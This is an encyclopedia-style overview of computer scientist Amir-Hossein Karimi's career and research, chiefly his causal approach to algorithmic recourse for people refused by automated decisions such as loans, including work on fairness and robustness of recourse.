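# Amir-Hossein Karimi: career and research on causal and trustworthy machine learning

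## Studies in Toronto and Waterloo, and the problem he took up (to 2018)

Amir-Hossein Karimi is a computer scientist and assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he holds the Val O'Donovan Chair in Trustworthy AI. His main subject is algorithmic recourse, the explanations and recommended actions that let a person reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. He approaches it through causal inference, the study of what would happen if someone changed something, rather than of which things tend to occur together.

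Other researchers cite him mainly for work from his doctoral years. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued that advice to a rejected applicant must account for how changing one of the applicant's circumstances affects the others. A second paper that year, *Algorithmic Recourse under Imperfect Causal Knowledge*, dealt with the case in which nobody knows those effects exactly. Recent papers such as *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cite both. He was also first author of a survey of the field in *ACM Computing Surveys*.

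### Education

Karimi earned a bachelor's degree in Engineering Science at the University of Toronto in 2015 and received its Spirit of Engineering Science Award the same year, according to the University of Waterloo's profile page *Amir-Hossein Karimi*. Before returning to university, he worked as a software engineer at Facebook and BlackBerry. He also co-founded a start-up, Brizi, which won one of a handful of national places at Next 36, a Canadian institute for entrepreneurs. He liked the engineering, but "I missed math", he told Mayer (2018) in *Waterloo grad students win prestigious Alumni Gold Medals*.

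At Waterloo he wrote a master's thesis in computer science under Ali Ghodsi (statistics) and Alexander Wong (systems design engineering). During his final year he also advised young companies as Scientist in Residence at Next AI, a Toronto incubator. He graduated in 2018 with the university's Alumni Gold Medal for the outstanding academic record in a master's programme, and won a Canada Graduate Scholarship from NSERC, the federal agency that funds science and engineering research. By the time he received the medal that October, he had begun a doctorate in Germany.

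### Key-value memory networks

Karimi's earliest widely known paper is *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016), on software that answers factual questions. He was the fourth of six authors, all at Facebook AI Research in New York. Most systems of the time looked answers up in a knowledge base, a store of facts in the fixed form "subject, relation, object". Knowledge bases are easy to search but always incomplete. Wikipedia contains far more, but in ordinary sentences, which are much harder for a machine to use.

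The team started from an existing design, the memory network, which stores facts in slots and learns which slots matter for a given question. They split each slot into a key, which should match the question, and a value, which should match the answer. For the knowledge-base entry recording that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key is "Blade Runner, directed by" and the value is "Ridley Scott". For running text, the key can be a window of several words around a name, and the value can be the name itself. Another variant uses the article's title as the value, since the answer is often the title of a film's page.

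To answer a question, a quick filter first keeps only the slots whose key shares a reasonably uncommon word with the question. The network turns the question and each remaining key into vectors, *q* and *kᵢ*, and compares them to give each slot a probability *pᵢ*, which is higher for closer matches. It then sums the values, weighted by these probabilities, to get *o* = Σ *pᵢvᵢ*. It adds *o* to *q*, transforms the sum with a learned matrix, and searches again with this new query, so that what it found first can guide the next search. After a set number of rounds (two worked best on Wikipedia text), it picks the candidate answer that best fits the final query. Ordinary gradient-based training adjusts all the parts together.

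To compare sources of knowledge fairly, the team built WikiMovies, a set of about 100,000 questions on films that could be answered from either a knowledge base or the matching Wikipedia articles. With the human-made knowledge base, the new network's first answer was right 93.9% of the time, against 78.5% for the older memory network. Reading Wikipedia directly, it scored 76.2%, against 69.9%. It scored only 68.3% with a knowledge base that other software had extracted from the same articles. Miller and colleagues used artificial documents to explain part of the gap of nearly 18 points between Wikipedia and the human-made knowledge base. Rewriting each fact as a simple template sentence cut the score from 93.9% to 82.9%. On WikiQA, an older benchmark with questions on any topic, the network scored 0.7069 on the main ranking measure, against 0.7058 for the best earlier method, a difference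 too small to mean much.

### Random projections

Karimi's own research at Waterloo was more mathematical. His thesis, Karimi (2018), *Exploring New Forms of Random Projections for Prediction and Dimensionality Reduction*, concerns ways of describing data with fewer numbers. One example is a video of a man's face in 2,000 frames of 28 by 20 pixels. Each frame is a list of 560 numbers, but little changes between frames except the angle of the head and the expression, so two numbers per frame may capture most of what matters. The standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which the data vary most, but it requires heavy computation when the data set is large.

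A random projection skips the analysis. One fills a matrix with random numbers, without looking at the data, and multiplies every data point by it. That this works at all follows from a theorem, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. For *n* points and an error tolerance ε, a projection into *k* dimensions can keep the squared distance between every pair of points within a fraction ε of its true value, provided that

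*k* ≥ 4 log *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

The original number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. Ten thousand points with a tolerance of 20% need roughly 2,100 dimensions, whether each point began with five thousand numbers or five million.

The thesis contains three variations on this idea. In one, Karimi drew the random numbers from distributions modelled on the strengths of synapses in the human visual cortex, and tested the method on image classification with few training examples. In another, he combined many nonlinear random projections. The third became a separate paper, *SRP* (Karimi, Wong and Ghodsi, 2018), which addressed a weakness of random projections, which is that they are chosen without regard to the task. For telling handwritten digits apart, the useful directions are those that separate the digits, and these need not be the ones that preserve distances in general.

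An existing technique, supervised principal component analysis, does look for such directions. It starts from two tables, one recording how similar each pair of data points is and the other, *L*, how similar their labels are, and seeks the projection under which the two tables agree most. The measure of agreement is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which picks up nonlinear as well as linear dependence. The best projection consists of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix

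*Q* = *XHLHXᵀ*,

where *X* holds the data and *H* subtracts the average. Extracting those eigenvectors is the slow step, and Karimi and colleagues found a way around it. The label table can be written as a product, *L* = *ΨᵀΨ*, so *Q* is the matrix *XHΨᵀ* multiplied by its own transpose. One can therefore use *XHΨᵀ* as the projection straight away. A known trick with random features supplies an approximate *Ψ* cheaply, with as many rows as one wants dimensions in the result.

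They proved that, with an exact *Ψ*, the new embedding matches the old one apart from a rotation and a stretching along each direction. Unlike rotation, stretching changes the distances between points, so the proof does not establish that the new method works as well in practice. They tested this on five data sets, synthetic and real, including the 60,000 training images of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, by giving each new item the label of its nearest neighbour in the reduced space. Accuracy was close to that of the slower methods, and computation was one to two orders of magnitude faster. Most of the saving is in the nonlinear version, where the old method's running time grows with the cube of the number of samples and the new method's grows with roughly the square.

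Karimi worked with Wong and others on counting cells in scans of the human cornea (2011). In *Discovery Radiomics via a Mixture of Deep ConvNet Sequencers* (2017), he and six colleagues used neural networks to classify prostate cancer from MRI scans.

### The refused loan

In his doctorate, Karimi took up a question his earlier work had not addressed, which was what a prediction means for the person it concerns. On the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Amir Hossein Karimi*, he described machine learning's increasing role in decisions on bail, loans and medication. Such decisions call for an explanation of how the system arrived at its output and a suggestion of what to do about it, and he concentrated on the suggestion. Speaking to the technology news site Synced (2020), he gave the example of someone turned down by a bank, asking "Why did the individual not get the loan?"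 and what that person could change to get a better answer next time.

The most influential answer then available was *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter and Mittelstadt, specialists in the law and ethics of data, and Russell, a computer scientist. They were responding to a dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They held that it contains no such legally binding right, and that a useful explanation need not describe the model's inner workings, which may involve millions of interacting variables and which companies have reasons to keep secret. It should help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one later.

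They proposed the counterfactual explanation for this purpose. It describes the closest set of feature values (the model's inputs) that would have received the other decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. She can check this and perhaps act on it, and the bank discloses nothing else about its model.

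Finding such an explanation is a search problem. Let *x* be the applicant's actual features, *f* the model and *y′* the result she wants. The task is to find the alternative features *x′* that solve

min over *x′*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The first term penalises missing the desired result, and the second measures how far the alternative is from the real person. In practice one raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to *y′*. For the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, then summing these values. This makes pounds and years comparable. It also favours alternatives that change only one or two features, which people find easier to follow.

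The results depend heavily on that choice of distance. The three researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, a plain squared distance absurdly suggested a grade average of 8.4. The weighted distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the LSAT score to 34.9. For two black students, however, the closest alternative included being white. This is useless as advice but valuable as grounds for contesting a decision, because it shows that the model's output depends on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged does not prove that the output is independent of race.

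A counterfactual explanation, by definition, changes some features and holds the others constant. Wachter and colleagues knew that this treats features as independent of one another. They defended it on the grounds that accurate causal models are hard to build, harder to explain to the public, and unnecessary for some purposes, such as spotting an error in one's file. This defence is fair when a person wants to understand or contest a decision, but weaker when she wants to act on the explanation, because changing one thing in her life usually changes others.

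### Three causal terms

Stating that difficulty exactly takes some vocabulary from causal inference, which Karimi's later work uses throughout. A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable is produced by its causes and an unobserved noise term. Karimi and colleagues give a small one for a loan applicant, in which people put aside 30% of their salary:

savings := 0.3 × salary + *U*.

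The noise term *U* covers everything else that affects this person's savings, such as a gift or unusual thrift. The sign := shows that the influence runs one way, from salary to savings.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, which also changes the variables that depend on it. Setting salary to $85,000, for example, is written do(salary := $85,000). The intervention replaces the equation that normally determines salary and leaves the others unchanged, so raising salary also raises savings. Intervening on savings, for example by depositing money borrowed from relatives, does not change salary, even though people with larger savings earn more on average.

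A structural counterfactual is what one individual's features would have been under an intervention, computed in three steps from a structural causal model. In one example, the model sets savings equal to 30% of salary plus a noise term, *U*, and an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The first step, abduction, infers her *U* from these facts. Since 30% of her salary is $22,500, *U* must be $2,500. The second step, action, sets her salary to $85,000. The third, prediction, uses the same *U* to calculate the savings she would have had, which are $25,500 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

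A structural counterfactual is the predicted result of a particular action. A counterfactual explanation, despite the similar name, gives a set of features that the model would accept, but not how to reach them. Computing a structural counterfactual also requires much more knowledge: the equations must be correct, each person's noise terms must be recoverable from the data, and no hidden factor can influence several of the variables at once.

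## Doctoral research on recourse as a causal problem (2018 to 2021)

Karimi began his doctorate in October 2018 at the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, a joint programme of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and ETH Zurich. The doctorate was also a project of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning laboratories. The project description, *Causality of Enhanced Model Interpretability*, lists Bernhard Schölkopf of the Tübingen institute as his host, and Thomas Hofmann of ETH as host for an exchange year from September 2020. Schölkopf co-wrote the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference*. Isabel Valera, who moved from Tübingen to Saarland University during these years, supervised Karimi jointly with Schölkopf, according to her group's page on Karimi. His funding came from NSERC, the Center and a Google PhD Fellowship.

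Valera co-wrote all four of the main papers from this period. In the earliest, Karimi and his co-authors assumed that counterfactual explanations were the right thing to compute and looked for a better way to compute them. In the later papers, he and his co-authors argued that a person who wants to act needs something other than a counterfactual explanation.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

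Wachter and colleagues' search adjusts a person's features step by step, following the model's gradient. It cannot handle models without a gradient, such as decision trees, and it may not find the nearest alternative. Other methods worked only for trees or only for linear models. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) turned the search into a logic problem. Their method, MACE, uses tools from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

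MACE first rewrites the trained model as a formula that is true exactly when the model gives output *y* for input *x*. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf becomes a clause such as "*x*₁ = 1 and *x*₃ > 0 and *y* = 0", and MACE joins these clauses with "or". The same method works for neural networks but needs more clauses. For example, a common kind of unit outputs its input *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise, which becomes "(output = *z* and *z* ≥ 0) or (output = 0 and *z* < 0)". Another formula requires the alternative to lie within a distance δ of the real person. Others exclude alternatives that make no sense, such as a lower age or two marital statuses at once.

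MACE then passes all the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying them or proves that none exist. Distances run from 0 to 1, so MACE first tries δ = 0.5. It next tries 0.25 if the solver finds an alternative, or 0.75 if the solver proves that none exists. Each round halves the range of possible distances to the nearest counterfactual. Ten rounds narrow that range to less than a thousandth, and 17 to less than a hundred-thousandth. MACE also gives the user a lower bound, a distance within which no acceptable alternative exists.

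The team tested MACE on three data sets often used to study consequential decisions: Adult (45,222 people, with their incomes), Credit (29,623 credit card clients) and COMPAS (5,278 criminal defendants). On each they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and looked for explanations for 500 people with unfavourable predictions. They compared MACE with three alternatives. One picks the most similar real person in the data who got the other result. The other two are Feature Tweaking, which works on trees and forests, and Actionable Recourse, which works on linear models.

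MACE finds an answer for everyone by design. Feature Tweaking returned no realistic alternatives until the team modified it, after which it covered 68% to 100% of people on Credit and COMPAS but nobody on Adult, which mixes many types of variable. Actionable Recourse covered everyone on Credit and COMPAS but at most 18% on Adult. Where another method found an answer, MACE's was closer by an average of 70.2% on Adult, 75.4% on Credit and 21.1% on COMPAS. These averages include the comparison with real people in the data, who are seldom very close. When the team measured distance by the average change across features, MACE improved on Actionable Recourse by only 3% to 5% on Adult.

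The guarantee can make MACE much slower than the rival methods, which needed at most 30 seconds per person. MACE was about as fast on logistic regression, but in the slowest setting it averaged more than 12 hours per person on a neural network with only two layers of ten units. Karimi co-authored a follow-up, *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), which replaced the solver with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique for problems that mix whole-number and continuous variables. The new method kept the guarantees for neural networks and ran about as fast as gradient-based methods.

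MACE does not account for how changing one feature may affect another, as an example in its paper shows. A model predicts that John, whose latest bill was $370 and latest payment $40, will default on his loan. MACE finds several changes that would reverse the prediction. He could pay $1,448 with his bill almost unchanged, clear the bill and pay $1,241, or clear the bill, pay $390 and hold a graduate degree. But studying for a degree would itself affect what John can pay.

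### From explanations to actions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera addressed this problem in the 2020 paper that introduced causal recourse, which they presented at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in 2021. In their main example, a bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000.

The applicant from the savings example has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, so she scores $200,000 and is $25,000 short. She would need a salary of $100,000 if her balance stayed fixed, or a balance of $30,000 if her salary stayed fixed. A counterfactual explanation would give her these two answers.

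But her balance would not stay fixed, because 30% of any raise goes into savings. Each extra dollar of salary raises her score by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. A raise of $10,000 is enough, because it brings her balance to $28,000 and her score to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Reaching a salary of $100,000 would take a raise two and a half times as large as the one she needs.

Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues give the example of farmers choosing where to plant rice to increase their yield. An explanation might recommend higher ground, with everything else unchanged. But temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, and the colder air may cancel the benefit. The three researchers proved that, in general, changing the features an explanation lists will produce the profile it describes only if those features don't affect any others. Otherwise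 the person would also have to hold the affected features fixed, which may be difficult or impossible.

They therefore replaced the search for the nearest acceptable profile with a search for the cheapest sufficient action:

min over *A*: cost(*A*; *x*), subject to *h*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x*).

Here *x* is the person's current profile, *h* is the decision model, and *x′* is the structural counterfactual, the profile she would have after action *A*. The search is limited to actions she can perform and, if desired, to realistic profiles.

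Another of their examples, based on a German credit data set, shows how to compute *x′*. In it, gender and age influence how much credit a person gets, and the amount influences the repayment period. The model rates a 32-year-old man with $1,938 of credit over 24 months as a risky customer.

- **Abduction.** The equations predict an amount for a man of 32 and a repayment period for $1,938. The differences between these predictions and his actual figures are his noise terms.
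- **Action.** Suppose he waits a year and takes $800 less. His age becomes 33 and the amount $1,138, whatever the equations for those two variables would have given.
- **Prediction.** The equation for the repayment period still holds. With the new amount and his old noise term, it gives 22 months.

The model accepts this new profile. When noise is simply added to each equation, as here, one formula covers the calculation for every feature *i* that the person does not act on:

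*x′ᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *fᵢ*(new values of its causes) − *fᵢ*(old values of its causes).

The nearest counterfactual explanation for the same man changes only his age, to 38, so he would have to wait six years. By the researchers' measure, the causal recommendation takes 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, actions based on counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort than causal recommendations when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

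Unsurprisingly, the causal recommendations had a lower cost of recourse, the number that represents a person's effort. If the causal model is correct, the lowest-cost sufficient action cannot have a higher cost than one taken from an explanation, because the search considers both. The experiments only measure how much lower the cost is, which depends on how cost is defined. Karimi and colleagues divided each change by the range of the feature. By that measure, the loan applicant's $10,000 raise has about half the cost of a $5,000 deposit, though many people would find the deposit easier.

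The causal view also allows finer distinctions about what a person can change. Nobody can change their race. A credit score can change, but only as a result of something else, such as higher savings, while a person can change their bank balance directly. Actions also differ in how they affect the causal model. An applicant who borrows from relatives adds to her balance but continues to save, so the model should keep the savings equation and add the loan to it. By contrast, a farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse removes the effect of altitude on temperature.

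### When the equations are unknown

All this requires the true causal graph, which shows which variables influence which, and the true equations. Karimi and colleagues acknowledged that people rarely have either, but answered that the same criticism applies to every method that recommends actions in the real world. Even methods that ignore causes make a causal assumption, because they assume that the features do not affect one another. This is a good reply to rival researchers, but a bank with the wrong equations could still give an applicant bad recommendations.

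In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) asked what recourse a lender can still promise when it doesn't know the true causal equations. Karimi and Julius von Kügelgen, a doctoral student in Tübingen and Cambridge, contributed equally. The team first proved that nobody can in general guarantee recourse without those equations, however much data they collect, unless the action affects no other features.

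The proof uses two causal models that no data can tell apart. In both, a variable *X*₃ depends on a hidden number *U*, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *K*. Under certain conditions, *X*₃ equals *U* in one model and *K* − *U* in the other. Because *K* − *U* is also equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *K*, the models give identical results across a population, even in a randomised experiment. But suppose that one person's data show that her *U* is 0, and that an action would bring about those conditions. Her *X*₃ would then become 0 in one model and *K* in the other. If the bank's decision depends on *X*₃, the same advice could succeed under one model and fail under the other.

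The researchers therefore aimed for recourse that probably works, and assumed that the causal graph, at least, is known. They developed two methods. One assumes that each variable is some function of its causes plus bell-shaped noise. Instead of picking one function, it uses a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to all the functions that might fit the data. The result is a range of possible outcomes for the applicant. The method recommends an action only if the model's average score over these outcomes clears the bar with room to spare:

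average score ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of the score).

A larger γ makes the advice safer and usually more expensive.

The other method requires no assumptions about the form of the equations. It estimates how the action would work on average for people who share the features that the action leaves unaffected, rather than predicting what would happen to this particular applicant. Neural networks learn from the data how each variable is distributed given its causes. Since the action has to suit a whole group, it tends to require more effort from the applicant.

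The team tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true equations and could check whether each recommended action worked. They used three small models with three variables each, and a loan model with seven variables, including income, savings and education. For comparison, they fitted a single best guess at the equations, using either straight lines or flexible curves. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that succeeded. In the loan column, the bank decides by logistic regression.

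| Method | Linear equations | Nonlinear equations | Noise not additive | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, straight lines | 100 | 54 | 98 | 19 |
| Best guess, flexible curves | 90 | 91 | 70 | 41 |
| Gaussian process | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Average over similar people | 89 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

A single guess can do well if it has the right form but very badly otherwise. On the loan model, the Gaussian process method always succeeded, and its recommendations took 14% more effort to follow than those of a method that knew the true equations. Recommendations based on averaging over similar people took 50% more. The methods differed less in reliability when the bank used a different model. With a random forest, for instance, even the straight-line guess succeeded 94% of the time.

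### When the graph is unknown too

Both methods still need the causal graph, but observational data usually fit several graphs equally well. Karimi returned to this problem with colleagues at Waterloo in November 2026. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. Savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. The action that takes the least effort under each assumption fails under the other. An action that sets both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either assumption.

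Their stricter method searches for the action that takes the least effort among those that succeed under every graph compatible with the data, and uses Gaussian processes to allow for uncertainty about the equations within each graph. Sometimes no single action succeeds under every graph, even though each graph has one that would. A looser method therefore accepts an action that succeeds under a chosen share of the graphs, and the user can weight the graphs by plausibility.

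In simulations with three variables and linear equations, the strict method found an action for about 91% of people, and about 99% of these actions worked. With 20 variables in a chain, it found an action for only 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of these actions worked. Requiring success under only 80% of the 20 candidate graphs raised the number of recommendations to 436 but cut the number that worked to 184. This looser rule let an action fail under four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them. All 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so a lender who didn't know the true causal model would have had no warning of the failures.

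Relaxing the rule helps more when people have few options. In a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs, where applicants could not add to their savings directly, the strict method found an action for only 19 applicants in 1,000. Requiring success under half the graphs raised this to 202, and Li and colleagues report that more people also truly succeeded.

This only partly resolves the objection. The lender no longer needs to know the true graph, but it needs a list of graphs that includes it, and that list can grow exponentially with the number of links whose direction is uncertain. The methods also assume that no hidden factor influences several variables at once.

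### The survey

While working on these papers, Karimi also reviewed the field in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020), later published in a journal as *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022). The survey separates two questions that a rejected loan applicant might ask. The answer to "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" is a contrastive explanation, the survey's term for a counterfactual explanation, and the answer to "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" is a consequential recommendation. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (October 2026), a thesis on recourse, still presents these as two of the best-known formulations of the problem.

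A recommendation includes an explanation, since it predicts the person's resulting profile, but the reverse is not true. The great majority of the more than 50 technical papers in the survey produce only explanations. Karimi and colleagues attribute this to the extra causal assumptions that recommendations need. They argue that recommendations should still be the main goal, because a person seeking recourse cares about effort, not about how similar her new profile is to the old one.

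The similarity between two profiles doesn't always reflect the effort needed to move from one to the other. Someone who takes too much headache medicine makes more effort than someone who takes the right dose, and may end up further from recovery. The distance between two bank balances is the same in both directions, but saving $500 is harder than spending it. The survey also distinguishes a plausible profile from a feasible action. A student from the Middle East denied a US visa may closely resemble successful applicants born elsewhere, but she cannot change where she was born.

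Karimi and colleagues found several gaps besides the neglect of causes. Researchers had no common benchmark, so they could not properly compare their methods. The survey proposes a public competition to address this. Most work assumed the model and the world stay the same while the applicant carries out the advice. It also assumed she acts alone, although a campaign that changes a law could help many people with something none of them could change individually. The survey also raises questions of fairness and robustness, which Karimi pursued in his next papers.

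Explanations can also reveal too much. If an applicant is refused and shown the nearest profile that would have been accepted, she can infer that anyone whose profile is closer to hers was also refused. She may learn this about a friend with a similar profile. Someone who collects enough explanations can reconstruct the whole model. When several explanations are equally good, a lender can choose the one that makes it look best. A regulator could require the lender to give several different explanations, but each additional one reveals more about the model and about other applicants.

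## Fairness, robustness and the completed doctorate (2021 to 2023)

In his first papers on recourse, Karimi looked for the easiest action that would get a rejected person accepted. He and his co-authors then compared how much effort different people needed, and examined whether the advice would still work if something small went wrong. Karimi was second author on the three main papers from this later work, and first author on a related study of whether explanations reflect what a model predicts.

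### Equal decisions, unequal costs

Julius von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that a bank can approve the same share of applicants from two groups and still leave the rejected members of one group much further from approval. Von Kügelgen led the team of six, which presented the paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2022.

In their example, a bank approves credit cards for everyone whose income is above a threshold. The average income in each group equals the threshold, but incomes vary twice as much in one group, with a standard deviation of 2 rather than 1. The bank approves half of each group and, by assumption, all its decisions are correct, so they pass several standard tests of fair prediction. But rejected applicants in the more varied group are on average about 1.6 below the threshold, compared with 0.8 in the other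 group, so on average they have to raise their incomes twice as much.

Gupta and colleagues had proposed in 2019 to compare groups by their average distance from the decision boundary. Like counterfactual explanations, this ignores the effects of one feature on another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues replaced distance with *r*(*v*), the lowest cost of recourse for person *v* in a structural causal model. Their group criterion measures unfairness as

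max over groups *a*, *a′*: | average *r* in *a* − average *r* in *a′* |,

where each average covers the group's rejected members. Their individual criterion compares each person with a "twin", the structural counterfactual of that person in another group:

max over people *v* and groups *a*: | *r*(*v*) − *r*(*vₐ*) |.

The twin *vₐ* has the same noise terms as *v* but a different sex or nationality, for example, and any other differences that change would have caused. Recourse is fair by either criterion if the result is zero.

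Equal averages can hide unfairness to individuals. Suppose each person's noise term is a coin toss, and heads leads to approval in one group and tails in the other. The groups have the same approval rate and average cost, yet every person would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Individuals can also be treated unfairly when the decision would stay the same in either group. In the credit card example, a rejected applicant's twin is also rejected, but has to make up twice or half the shortfall.

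The team proved that recourse is fair to individuals if the model uses only features that group membership does not affect, and if people and their twins can take the same actions at the same cost. Excluding the other features can make the model less accurate. In one simulation, the accuracy of a logistic regression fell from 89.5% to 67.3%, then returned to 89.5% when the model could also use the noise terms behind the excluded features. The simulation supplied the true noise terms, but a real bank would have to estimate them using assumptions it cannot test.

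For a case study, the team trained a model on the Adult data without giving it sex, age or nationality. They then took ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of the eight groups defined by these attributes, and compared each person with seven twins. The average difference in recourse cost was 24.3 and the largest was 61.5. The largest difference was for a woman aged 38 or over from outside the US, a high school graduate who worked 25 hours a week without pay. Her lowest-cost recourse was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. Her twin, an American man in the same age group, could get a professional degree and a private-sector job, at a cost of 5.5.

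The size of this gap depends on how one measures effort. The woman's effort is measured as her 67 extra hours, and on the same scale a professional degree takes less effort than working six more hours a week. But if a degree had been enough for her, the search would have recommended it, because it took so much less effort. Under the model, a route open to her twin was therefore closed to her, and this finding does not depend on the scale.

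In the credit card example, only models that approve everyone or no one would equalise costs perfectly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore looked beyond the usual remedy for unfairness, changing the model, and considered societal interventions, which change the circumstances that produce the data. They simulated a subsidy of 1.5 for everyone in the more varied group whose income is more than 1.5 below the threshold. Nobody crosses the threshold, so the bank's decisions stay the same, but the group's average shortfall falls from about 1.6 to 0.9, close to the other group's 0.8. Of the subsidies of this type that they compared, this one reduced the gap most and cost the most. The policy is crude because someone who was 1.6 below the threshold overtakes someone who was 1.4 below it and received nothing. The team presented it as a toy example and wrote that the subject needs much more study.

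### Why the cheapest advice fails

In Karimi's main example, a loan applicant needs a score of $225,000, and a $10,000 raise would give her exactly that. If her bank balance then turns out to be a dollar lower than expected, the bank will reject her again. The action that requires the least effort takes a person only as far as the decision boundary. If the recommended raise had put her above it, a slightly smaller raise would also have worked.

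Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) proved in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that, however small an error one allows, some error of that size makes the action requiring the least effort fail. They presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. The proof assumes that larger changes always take more effort, that anyone who can make a change can also make part of it, and that noise is an added term in each causal equation. Most research on recourse makes similar assumptions.

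A bank could honour its promise even if the applicant narrowly misses the bar. But if her working hours have fallen in the meantime and she really is likely to default, the loan could harm them both. The three researchers preferred to build in a margin from the start. They defined an action as robust if it works for everyone within a distance ε of the applicant:

*h*(*x′* after action *a*) = 1 for all *x′* within ε of *x*.

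They measured this distance causally. If a person's salary is lower than the bank thinks, her savings will probably be lower too.

When the model and the causal equations are linear, the remedy is simply to calculate the easiest action that meets a higher threshold. Suppose the applicant's salary could be $100 lower than reported, and her balance could be a further $100 lower for unrelated reasons. The first error would reduce her score by $250, since her savings would also fall, and the second by $500. The bank should therefore aim for a score of $225,750 and recommend a raise of $10,300 instead of $10,000.

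For neural networks, the method repeatedly searches for the error that would most damage the current advice and adjusts the advice to withstand it. The search can miss the worst error, so this version does not guarantee robust advice. Robust recourse may not exist. If the model accepts people only in bands narrower than the possible errors, no action works reliably, even though everyone has some action that can work.

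The team tested these methods on four real data sets and a partly simulated one about loans. Errors of between a millionth and a hundredth of a standard deviation were enough to make ordinary recommendations fail. For age in the Adult data, a hundredth of a standard deviation is about 50 days. The robust recommendations for linear models withstood every error of the size they were designed for, with almost no unnecessary margin. Those for neural networks withstood errors of up to a hundredth of a standard deviation, but some failed with errors ten times larger.

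A safety margin makes recourse harder for the applicant. To move some of this burden to the lender, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the model with penalties for relying on features that people cannot change and for departing from a straight line near the data. Many more people then had robust recourse, generally with similar or less effort. Accuracy did not fall on three of the five data sets, and fell by at most 3% on the others.

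That is a small drawback, but some of the recourse was unrealistic. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the only feature people could change was their number of prior convictions, which the experiment allowed them to reduce.

### Fairness as a kind of robustness

Robust recourse can still be unfair, because a person and their counterfactual twin in another protected group may need different actions. In *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Ehyaei, Karimi and two colleagues combined robustness and fairness by setting the distance between protected groups to zero when defining a small error. A man's female twin is then at zero distance from him, so any robust advice for him must also work for her. Since both twins need an action that works for the same set of people, they face the same cost of recourse.

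The result requires all protected groups to be at distance zero from one another and the values of every other categorical feature to be some distance apart. The allowed error must be smaller than those distances. The proof that such recourse exists covers linear models and linear causal equations, and requires at least one influential feature that a person can change without limit. It also leaves out people whose twins would have received a different decision in the first place, though they may have the strongest complaint.

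The title is therefore easy to misread, because robustness in the earlier sense does not imply fairness. In Ehyaei and colleagues' simulations, recommendations that were robust in that sense remained unfair with every model they tried. Their own method achieved perfect fairness, as its definition ensures, but it does so by requiring more effort. As the allowed error shrinks to zero, the effort required of each person approaches that required of the twin with the hardest task. If a man needs a raise of $1,000 and his female twin needs $2,000, the method recommends a $2,000 raise to both, which makes them equal but makes it no easier for the woman to get a loan.

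### Accepted but no better off

All these papers count recourse as successful if it changes the model's decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) objected to this in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. An action can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it predicts, such as whether a person will repay a loan.

In their example, careful drivers tend to buy minivans, so a car insurer's model has learned that minivans have fewer accidents. A reckless driver who follows advice to buy one will get a cheaper policy but have just as many accidents. If enough people do this, minivans will stop being a sign of careful driving. The insurer will then retrain its model, and drivers who bought a minivan to get a cheaper policy may lose the discount.

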